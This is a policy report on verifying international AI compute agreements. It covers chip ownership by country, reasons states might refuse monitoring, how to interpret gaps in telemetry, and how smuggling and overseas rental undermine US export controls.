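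Europe already buys a substantial number of chips. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects to strengthen a country's own AI capabilities, and it says the main customers are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. But customers don't always install their chips in their home country. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a large cluster in New Jersey that Microsoft probably uses. An agreement that assigned chips to states by purchaser would list that cluster under the Netherlands, although inspectors would have to visit it in the United States.

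### The makers

The states that make AI chips mostly differ from those that host them. American companies design nearly all of the chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a summary of Epoch's sales data, shows that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the total for the five large designers. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. The four American companies together shipped about 97% of the total.

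That quarter's shipments came to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the world's stock at the end of the year. Because the stock grows this fast, control over new chips matters more than it would in a mature industry. A holdout that could not buy new chips would keep its existing ones but soon have a much smaller share of the total.

The designers depend on a few suppliers, mostly abroad: TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the three memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC fabricates the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for several years.

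China is the main exception to this dependence. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei supplies about 700,000 of China's 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents, with the rest coming from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others. Foreign monitors could not count these chips by watching TSMC. But Chinese production is small by world standards, and a shortage of memory limits it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips will also get far more computation from each gigabyte.

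American export decisions could therefore change China's position faster than its own factories can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so a sale of that size would more than double the stock inside China.

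### Whose refusal would matter most

To compare states, suppose that one of them refuses monitoring while all the others accept it. The damage depends on how much compute it could use unobserved, whether it could keep acquiring chips, and whether another government could supply the missing information. On the figures for 2026, the main states sort as follows:

| State | Main role | Effect if it alone refused |
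|---|---|---|
| United States | Host, owner, user and designer | Defeats the regime |
| China | Host, user and independent maker | Defeats the regime |
| Taiwan | Maker of nearly all advanced chips | Defeats chip tracking unless American designers fill in |
| Malaysia | Host of foreign and unidentified owners | Large gap |
| United Arab Emirates | Host and owner | Large gap once its campus is running |
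| South Korea | Maker of memory | Large gap if it supplies another holdout |
| Netherlands | Maker of lithography machines | Large gap, but slow to open |
| India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil | Planned hosts | Little change yet |
| Norway, Australia | Hosts of modest clusters | Little change |

Without the United States, a monitoring regime would miss around 70% of the world's AI compute and the sales records of the companies that design nearly all new AI chips.

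China's share is much smaller, so the case for calling its absence fatal is partly political. Chinese developers could carry out prohibited training. With chips running at half their rated speed, the Horinger site alone could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about three and a half hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for a ban in more permissive proposals, would take just under five months. A coalition could still try to proceed without China by cutting off its supply of chips, and judging by the production figures, China would probably fall steadily further behind. But the United States would have to hold its own developers below the limit while Chinese developers continued, and it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that for long.

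Taiwan hosts few of the chips it makes, but it matters for counting new ones. If TSMC kept shipping at its late-2025 rate and nobody recorded where the chips went, the uncounted stock would exceed the world's entire late-2025 stock in about 14 months. American designers order most of these chips, so their records could replace much of the missing factory data. Because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, it might have to cooperate through a separate arrangement in any case.

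Malaysia and the Emirates host AI chips on a similar scale, but a refusal would leave outsiders with different sources of information in each. If Malaysia refused monitoring, records would still be available from any American company that owns chips in Johor. At the Nusajaya site, where the owner is unknown, refusal could leave outsiders with little more than a satellite image of the roof. In the Emirates, G42 could refuse along with its government, and the best remaining source would be OpenAI, which uses the chips.

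South Korea and the Netherlands could do more damage through their exports than through the chips they host. Memory is China's tightest constraint, and if both China and South Korea stayed outside the agreement, South Korea could relieve that constraint by selling it memory. Dutch lithography machines would help a holdout only after it had built factories around them, which takes years. If either country refused monitors but still blocked sales to holdouts, the agreement would mainly lose one of several checks on how many chips TSMC makes.

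Britain, France, Canada and Singapore are harder to rank because no public count gives their national totals. Each probably has clusters large enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since even CoreWeave's Norwegian site could exceed it in under six hours. Norway's refusal would change little, because the United States could obtain records from CoreWeave. Japan hosts few chips so far, but its companies supply equipment and materials to chip factories, so its role in chipmaking, too, could matter more than the chips it hosts.

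Most other states have no large clusters, so their refusal would barely reduce coverage. The nuclear test ban cannot enter into force without India, but in 2026 India could decline compute monitoring without leaving a large gap. That could change within a few years, as it did in Johor. Epoch projects about two million H100-equivalents for each gigawatt at the Emirati site in 2028. If India filled its announced five gigawatts at the same density, it would have about ten million, or half the world's total at the end of 2025.

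## Why would a state refuse monitors or withhold telemetry, and what does silence show?

The United States and China, whose refusal would do the most damage to a compute-monitoring regime, probably also have the most to protect from monitors. A state might refuse because it plans a banned training run, but most of the many other possible reasons apply to honest states too, so silence is hard to interpret.

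### Reasons to refuse

Military secrecy is probably the hardest objection to overcome. A cluster that trains commercial models may also work for an intelligence agency, and an inspector checking the training could learn about the intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an army that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though that information could be used for targeting.

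A state may also refuse monitoring to protect its companies' trade secrets. A full record of what a cluster has done would include a developer's model weights, training code and data, which are its most valuable property. A list of who owns which chips reveals much less, so a state might accept a chip register but refuse checks on use. Concern about trade secrets has blocked inspections before. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal verification system, and Harack and colleagues say one main reason is that inspectors would have had to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry.

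Some governments would object on grounds of sovereignty. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead the Executive Council, so other countries would admit inspectors from a body they do not control. The objection is stronger if the monitoring equipment can also switch chips off. Baker and colleagues warn that such equipment could become a weapon against the monitored state, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it. Governments could also repeat India's complaint that the nuclear test ban favoured the existing nuclear powers, since a ban on new large models would favour the countries that already have them.

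The cost of monitoring may be reason enough for a small state to refuse it. Monitoring is usually cheap compared with an arms race, but a country that was never going to train a large model saves nothing by avoiding the race. Under the draft, it would still have to search its territory for small clusters and keep its register up to date.

Other states may expect to join eventually but hold out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* cites the strategist Thomas Schelling on the tension between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best possible bargain.

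A state may also hope to gain while others hold back. Such a state does best if an agreement restrains the others and it stays outside. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that China benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States.

Finally, domestic politics may lead a government to refuse monitors that its own experts consider harmless. In *No Losers*, Perkovich attributes the apparent collapse of nuclear arms control partly to domestic politics that punish compromise.

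### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Both sides of an arms race could save money by agreeing to limits, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle, because the access that proves a state's compliance can also expose its weaknesses.

In their model, one state might secretly build a new weapon while another watches it. In each period the secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and if it does not succeed, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state has reason to comply if

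(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k,

where S is the most that the agreement can offer as a reward for compliance, G is what the state would gain from the finished weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is then 4, and monitors must catch the programme at least a third of the time in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

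The model assumes that everyone learns of a weapon once it is finished. That may be wrong for AI, because a developer can keep a finished AI system secret. If the system stayed secret, the λ on the left side would drop out, and monitors in the same example would have to catch 44% of attempts.

Access also has an upper limit, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. Inspectors who see more are more likely to catch cheating, but they also bring home information that would help in a war or an arms race. Past some point, the inspecting state would gain more by using that information than by keeping the agreement. The other state foresees this and refuses. No agreement is possible if proving compliance requires more access than is safe. In the model, an agreement would always be possible if access revealed only whether a state was complying, even with imperfect detection.

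Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. It did plan to resume the programmes after sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. He had some reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

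A state may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise of protection against Germany if this became known.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. Under the treaty the two countries signed in 1987, a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

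Scholars disagree about how much of this history the trade-off explains. Earlier work gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy only because the inspections that would reassure them are usually too dangerous to accept.

### Daley's application to AI

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) brought this trade-off into the debate about AI. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, develops it in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. This would give each country warning of what the other was doing without requiring either to stop training.

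Even this modest agreement could reveal a lot. To check a declaration, monitors might need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information shows how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work. Even telemetry that contains only totals can be revealing, because the timing of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages shows how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

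Daley's central claim is that these problems worsen one another. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, since it extracts more secrets from the same data. Negotiators faced a simpler version of this problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

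A state that leads in AI has less reason to join a monitoring agreement than a state that is behind. If the lead could become permanent, monitoring would warn the trailing state while it could still react, and the leader would lose part of its advantage. Daley therefore expects states to reach such an agreement only when neither side is confident that a temporary lead will last.

The United States leads in chip counts, so this argument predicts more reluctance in Washington. In Coe and Vaynman's history, however, the United States favoured inspections more than the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, because as an open society it had already revealed much of what inspectors would see. China would benefit from warning of American training runs, but like interwar Britain it might not want a rival to see exactly how far behind it was. Both countries therefore have a reason to join and a reason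 to refuse, and the balance could change whenever either revises its estimate of how long the American lead will last.

### Making access less revealing

Daley's main remedy is "filterability": monitors should receive evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues describe a system that comes close to this. It would work in four steps:

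1. While a cluster is running, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix the content of a piece of data without revealing it.
2. The state gives the commitments to the monitors and keeps the data.
3. It later sends the data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected, where computers confirm that the data match the commitments.
4. Software there checks the data against the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

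The result can be as short as "yes" or "no", so nobody could use it to smuggle out a large model's weights, which can fill terabytes.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's share. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state, citing an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions and related security hardware. If AI chips had flaws that software could not fix, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

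The neutral data center also has to satisfy two governments that distrust each other, so Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of it. The monitors would supply and guard the chips so they could trust the results. The inspected state would control all communication out of the building and search people as they left, to make sure that nothing but the results got out. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals.

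Another option is to monitor AI chips with separate devices that each do one simple job, such as recording network traffic. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A simple device does not need advanced manufacturing, so both sides could supervise its production at an older factory and take random samples apart. But a device outside the chip collects less information. According to Baker and colleagues, recording all traffic between AI chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment.

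Some checks need no access to data. The closest AI equivalent of the missile-factory sensor is a proposal by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, to link groups of, for example, 128 chips to each other only by slow cables. Each group could still run a chatbot, but the groups could not train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and keep watching them, but would not need to see the code.

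The simplest precaution is to keep AI chips away from other secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside advanced military equipment, because keeping them apart would make later inspections much easier to accept. The nuclear agreement with Iran relied on a similar separation, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants and none at military bases. This left a gap in monitoring, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might have found an agreement that also covered the bases too dangerous to sign.

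Separation cannot help with chips that an army itself uses. For those, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centers built in shipping containers. Monitors would inspect a container and install equipment in it. The army would then move the container to a secret location, and the equipment would keep reporting from there.

### What is feasible, and when

Few of these measures are ready. The main published estimates are:

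| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation, but uncertain reliability | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing AI chips | Design and testing in under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
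| New monitoring features inside AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Checking rules on data-center computation | Not possible today; possible after a few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Checking rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited today; still limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

Baker and colleagues give no dates and are more cautious. They expect states to be able to get around both the chip-based and the device-based methods until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as recognising data that a state has designed to fool the checks. Several months is a plausible estimate for building the external devices, but it is weak evidence of how long they would resist a skilled opponent.

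The methods available soonest depend on people, so they may become less effective as AI takes over more engineering work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses, and automating most of the work would leave far fewer.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitors will have to rely more on physical access until the private methods work. A government that refuses today can therefore give a credible innocent reason. That reason would become weaker if someone demonstrated a check that revealed only whether a state was complying.

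### How telemetry goes missing

A state that has accepted monitoring can still stop sending some or all of its data. There are four main ways in which this happens:

| Type | What monitors receive | Possible innocent cause | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Nothing from a site for a time | Broken meter or network fault | Separate meters fail together |
| Delay | Complete data, but late | Slow connection or security review | Late data do not match earlier commitments |
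| Selective withholding | Some sites or measurements but not others | Secret work that the rules allow | The missing data are those that would reveal training |
| Full cut-off | Nothing from any site, by government decision | Unrelated political dispute | The state is also buying or moving chips |

An outage is the most common reason for missing telemetry and usually the least worrying. The agreement can also allow a delay, since older data are less useful to a spy. The state could send daily commitments to the data and release the data a month later, and monitors would then know that nobody had rewritten the data in between. But a month is too long if the aim is to stop a training run, because 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Daley argues more generally that detection after a developer has trained and copied a model comes too late to warn other states,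 though it still gives them information.

Selective withholding is much easier to disguise as an outage than a full cut-off is. The stoppage at Russian radionuclide stations after the Nyonoksa explosion may have been disguised withholding of this kind. In 2023, by contrast, Russia openly suspended New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped the data exchanges it required. The United States knew that the stoppage was deliberate, but it still had to guess what Russia would do next.

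### What a silence shows

How much a silence reveals depends on how often innocent states fall silent. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a party is carrying out a banned run at a registered cluster in a given month. If the party is innocent, there is a 5% chance that telemetry stops because of an ordinary fault. If it is guilty, the chance is 60%, because it might try to fool the meters instead of silencing them. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a banned run after a silence is

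(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 / 0.061 ≈ 20%.

In whole numbers, 200 out of 10,000 cluster-months include a banned run, and telemetry stops in 120 of them. It also stops in 490 of the 9,800 months without a banned run, for a total of 610 silences. A banned run is therefore about ten times as likely in a month when telemetry stops as in an average month, but about four in five silences still occur in months without one.

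The answer changes greatly with the rate of innocent silence:

| Chance of silence if innocent | Chance of silence if guilty | Chance of a banned run after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 2% |

Reliable meters therefore make silence more informative, because if they rarely fail by accident, a failure deserves suspicion. But refusal reveals very little when a state has strong innocent reasons to refuse, as in the third row. American officials overlooked this when they judged Iraq's obstruction.

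The last row describes a holdout that has never sent data. It will be silent this month whether or not it is training a large model, so its silence doesn't change the estimate. The starting estimate for a holdout may well be higher than 2%, since it has promised nothing, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as its chip purchases. Its original decision to stay out may also have been weak evidence.

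A state could also try to make its silences uninformative. It might stage harmless outages for a year, until monitors came to expect them, and then start a banned run during the next one. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot commit a serious violation through a series of incidents that are each ambiguous.

### Agreed responses

If the chance of a banned run is 20%, an accusation would be wrong four times out of five, but doing nothing would be reckless. Rules agreed in advance avoid this dilemma. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a state guilty if it refuses to cooperate, or could make the refusal itself a breach. Presuming guilt risks repeating the error over Iraq. Making refusal a breach is safer because monitors need to show only that the data stopped, and the consequences can begin before anyone knows why.

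Backup sensors would settle many cases before they became disputes. Suppose a cluster has two meters that each fail innocently 5% of the time. If they share no power supply or network cable and fail independently, both will fail innocently at the same time 0.25% of the time. If a guilty party would silence both 60% of the time, a double failure would raise the chance of a banned run from 2% to 83%.

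Repair deadlines should depend on the size of the cluster. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 100 would take nearly four months. A one-week deadline would be reasonable for a cluster of 1,000 but too long for one of 10,000, which could reach that total in just over a day.

If the deadline passes, monitors should be able to inspect on request. Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification, then investigate the site and its staff, and use more intrusive methods only if doubt remained. For the largest clusters, inspectors would not have time to take these steps one after another. The draft's 24-hour challenge inspections would be just fast enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, but only if the Executive Council agreed to them immediately.

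The last step is to power down chips that monitors cannot check. Scher and colleagues make this the standard rule, while Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because of the economic cost. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so a cluster of 10,000 would lose $480,000 a day. That gives an honest operator a strong incentive to repair its meters quickly, but the shutdown would also interrupt every service that runs on the chips. A milder rule could require the operator to disconnect the fast links between groups of chips, which would let the cluster keep serving customers but prevent it from efficiently training a large model.

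A government that has decided on a full cut-off may ignore all of these steps. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as suspending reciprocal market access. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that shuts monitors out before it arms alerts its rivals immediately, while a state that cheats in secret may gain time before anyone reacts. A state planning a banned run would therefore often do better to keep sending most of its telemetry and blame the missing data on a technical fault, such as a damaged cable.

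## How does compute move to places without monitoring?

Nobody knows how often developers would move prohibited training runs abroad under a treaty, but US export controls offer the best available evidence. Since October 2022, they have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, while buyers in most other countries could still get them. Chinese companies responded by renting chips abroad, and smugglers brought chips into China.

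### How export controls differ from a treaty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on chips. These controls are one government's rules about who may have a chip, while a treaty would set shared rules about how chips may be used. China never agreed to the controls, and selling chips that the United States restricts is legal there.

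Enforcement is also under-resourced. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. It estimates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement spending. The parties to a treaty would at least police their own territory, but a holdout, roughly like China now, would have no duty to stop the trade.

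Companies would have different reasons to evade a treaty than they have to evade export controls. Export controls deny Chinese companies advanced chips even for ordinary work such as running a chatbot. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep serving customers, so only those that wanted to do a banned training run would need to go elsewhere. But the five leading American developers used more than twice as much compute at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies together, so a ban on their large training runs could displace far more work than export controls have.

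### Renting chips abroad

Renting was the easiest way around the controls because it was legal. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that supplying computing power through a cloud service is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent access to one in Malaysia, or even in the United States.

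*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes several cases of Chinese organizations using or seeking computing power abroad. In December 2025, the technology company Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a cloud company in Japan in a $1.2 billion deal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, though seeking access is weaker evidence than getting it.

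Tencent's 15,000 chips amount to about 37,500 H100-equivalents. If Tencent used them all for one training run, it could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under eight hours. INF Tech's chips would need about two days. Tan considers a cluster of that size far too small to train a new frontier model, which is a fair objection if the aim is to slow China's best developers. Under a treaty with a strict compute threshold, the same rental would be a serious gap.

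By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese companies have obtained more than twice as much compute through renting as through smuggling. Tan suspects that they preferred third countries to the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If Tan is right, the companies chose locations partly to avoid scrutiny, and developers avoiding a monitoring regime would probably do the same.

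### Building data centers abroad

A company that needs a large cluster for years may want a new building abroad, not just spare capacity in an existing one. If its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, it cannot simply fill that building with its own chips, because since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send it advanced chips anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this requirement still applied.

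Chinese companies usually get compute abroad by renting chips that another company owns. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute under contracts of five to seven years. Contracts that long can finance data centers that no one would otherwise have built, so a rule that pushes demand out of one country can create lasting capacity in another.

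### Diverting chips through third countries

Diversion occurs when chips leave the legal supply chain after a seemingly legitimate sale and reach a buyer who could not have bought them openly. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traces current routes into China through universities and shipments across Southeast Asia.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model extrapolates from cases reported in the press, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. In 2023 they had given even odds that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.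 Their later estimate is about eleven times that number.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, its researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They lowered this figure because some claims might be false and some chips might never have reached China. They then raised it to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators detect around a quarter of diversion, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, they estimated the number of sellers and the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

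The next table sets these estimates beside ChinaTalk's, using Epoch AI's conversions, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Year covered | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
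| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in chip numbers because Epoch assumes that smugglers handled more of the newest chips. The estimates broadly agree, but this is only modest evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch used the CNAS method to count sellers.

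Epoch's export-side estimate is more independent, but two cases supply about 90% of the computing power in the allegations behind it. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The assumed detection rate affects the estimate even more than these cases do. Each detected chip counts as four at a rate of 25%, and would count as ten at 10%.

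Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with roughly $3 billion of smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

### Moving staff and projects

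A developer could also move the project itself. Engineers can relocate, and code and data can cross a border in hours, so the destination needs only enough chips and electricity. This route is harder to measure than smuggling because customs officers have no shipments to count.

Export controls are a poor guide to how companies would respond to a monitoring treaty. The controls still apply to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese developer gains little by opening an office in another country unless it also changes who owns it. A treaty that bound companies only on the parties' territory would give them a much stronger reason to leave. An American laboratory that could not legally train a model in California might set up a new company in a holdout state, hire some of its former staff there and rent local chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes parties responsible for companies within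 their jurisdiction, but a new company with foreign owners could fall outside that jurisdiction.

### The American rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the rental route on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is based on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

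"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

That many H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. INF Tech's rental would have been about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's more than forty times. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. But it is still nearly fifty times the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty.

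Several provisions are meant to prevent evasion. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by splitting a cluster among buildings. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Data centers that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

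The rule reaches foreign data centers because they depend on American chips. It may be weaker inside the United States, because a sale between two companies there is not an export. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. A shift to American data centers would be fairly good for a monitoring regime, as long as the United States had joined it.

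### Early signs of an effect

The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Asian data centers have begun looking for American customers, and the head of the firm that publishes the price index says they are "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, citing Bloomberg). Both changes are consistent with Chinese demand leaving the market, but a single month's price change could have other causes, and part of the fall may have come before the rule.

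The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases, but it thinks the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, may have to postpone its next flagship model to 2027. That model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, so Z.AI's delay is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Moonshot's forecast does suggest that rented chips had become hard to replace.

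### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the share of the compute lost from monitored places that reappears in unmonitored ones:

leakage = compute gained in unmonitored places / compute lost from monitored places.

Suppose a treaty leads companies in its member states to stop using 100,000 H100-equivalents for large training runs. Over the next year, a holdout's capacity grows from 50,000 to 100,000. If local demand would have added 20,000 anyway, the treaty caused the other 30,000, and leakage is 30% (30,000 divided by the 100,000 that members stopped using). An analyst who ignored local demand would calculate 50%. Leakage can exceed 100%, for example if the holdout offers cheap electricity and developers build more there than they gave up at home.

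A similar rough calculation is possible for the export controls. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies had about 1.36 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic designers, and gained another 1.48 million by renting abroad and smuggling. We don't know how much compute they would have had without the controls, so the table shows results for two guesses, each expressed as a share of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

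| China's share without controls | Compute lost to controls | Leakage, rented and smuggled | Leakage, smuggled only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7 million | 89% | 27% |
| 25% | 3.7 million | 40% | 12% |

These percentages are illustrative. They probably overstate the effect of renting, because Chinese companies would have rented some chips abroad anyway to serve foreign customers. They also leave out the extra chips China has made at home because of the controls.

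The last column matters most for a treaty. If the main host countries joined, inspectors could visit the rented clusters, and most of the remaining leakage would be smuggled chips. On these guesses, leakage would fall by more than two thirds even if no smugglers were caught.

### What limits leakage

Electricity limits how quickly compute can move. A million H100s and the equipment around them draw about 1.5 gigawatts, which few countries could supply at short notice. Smaller amounts are less constrained. The Nusajaya site in Johor, for example, grew seventeenfold in less than two years. Available power can also attract compute. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) lists electricity and land among the factors that brought American and Chinese companies to the region.

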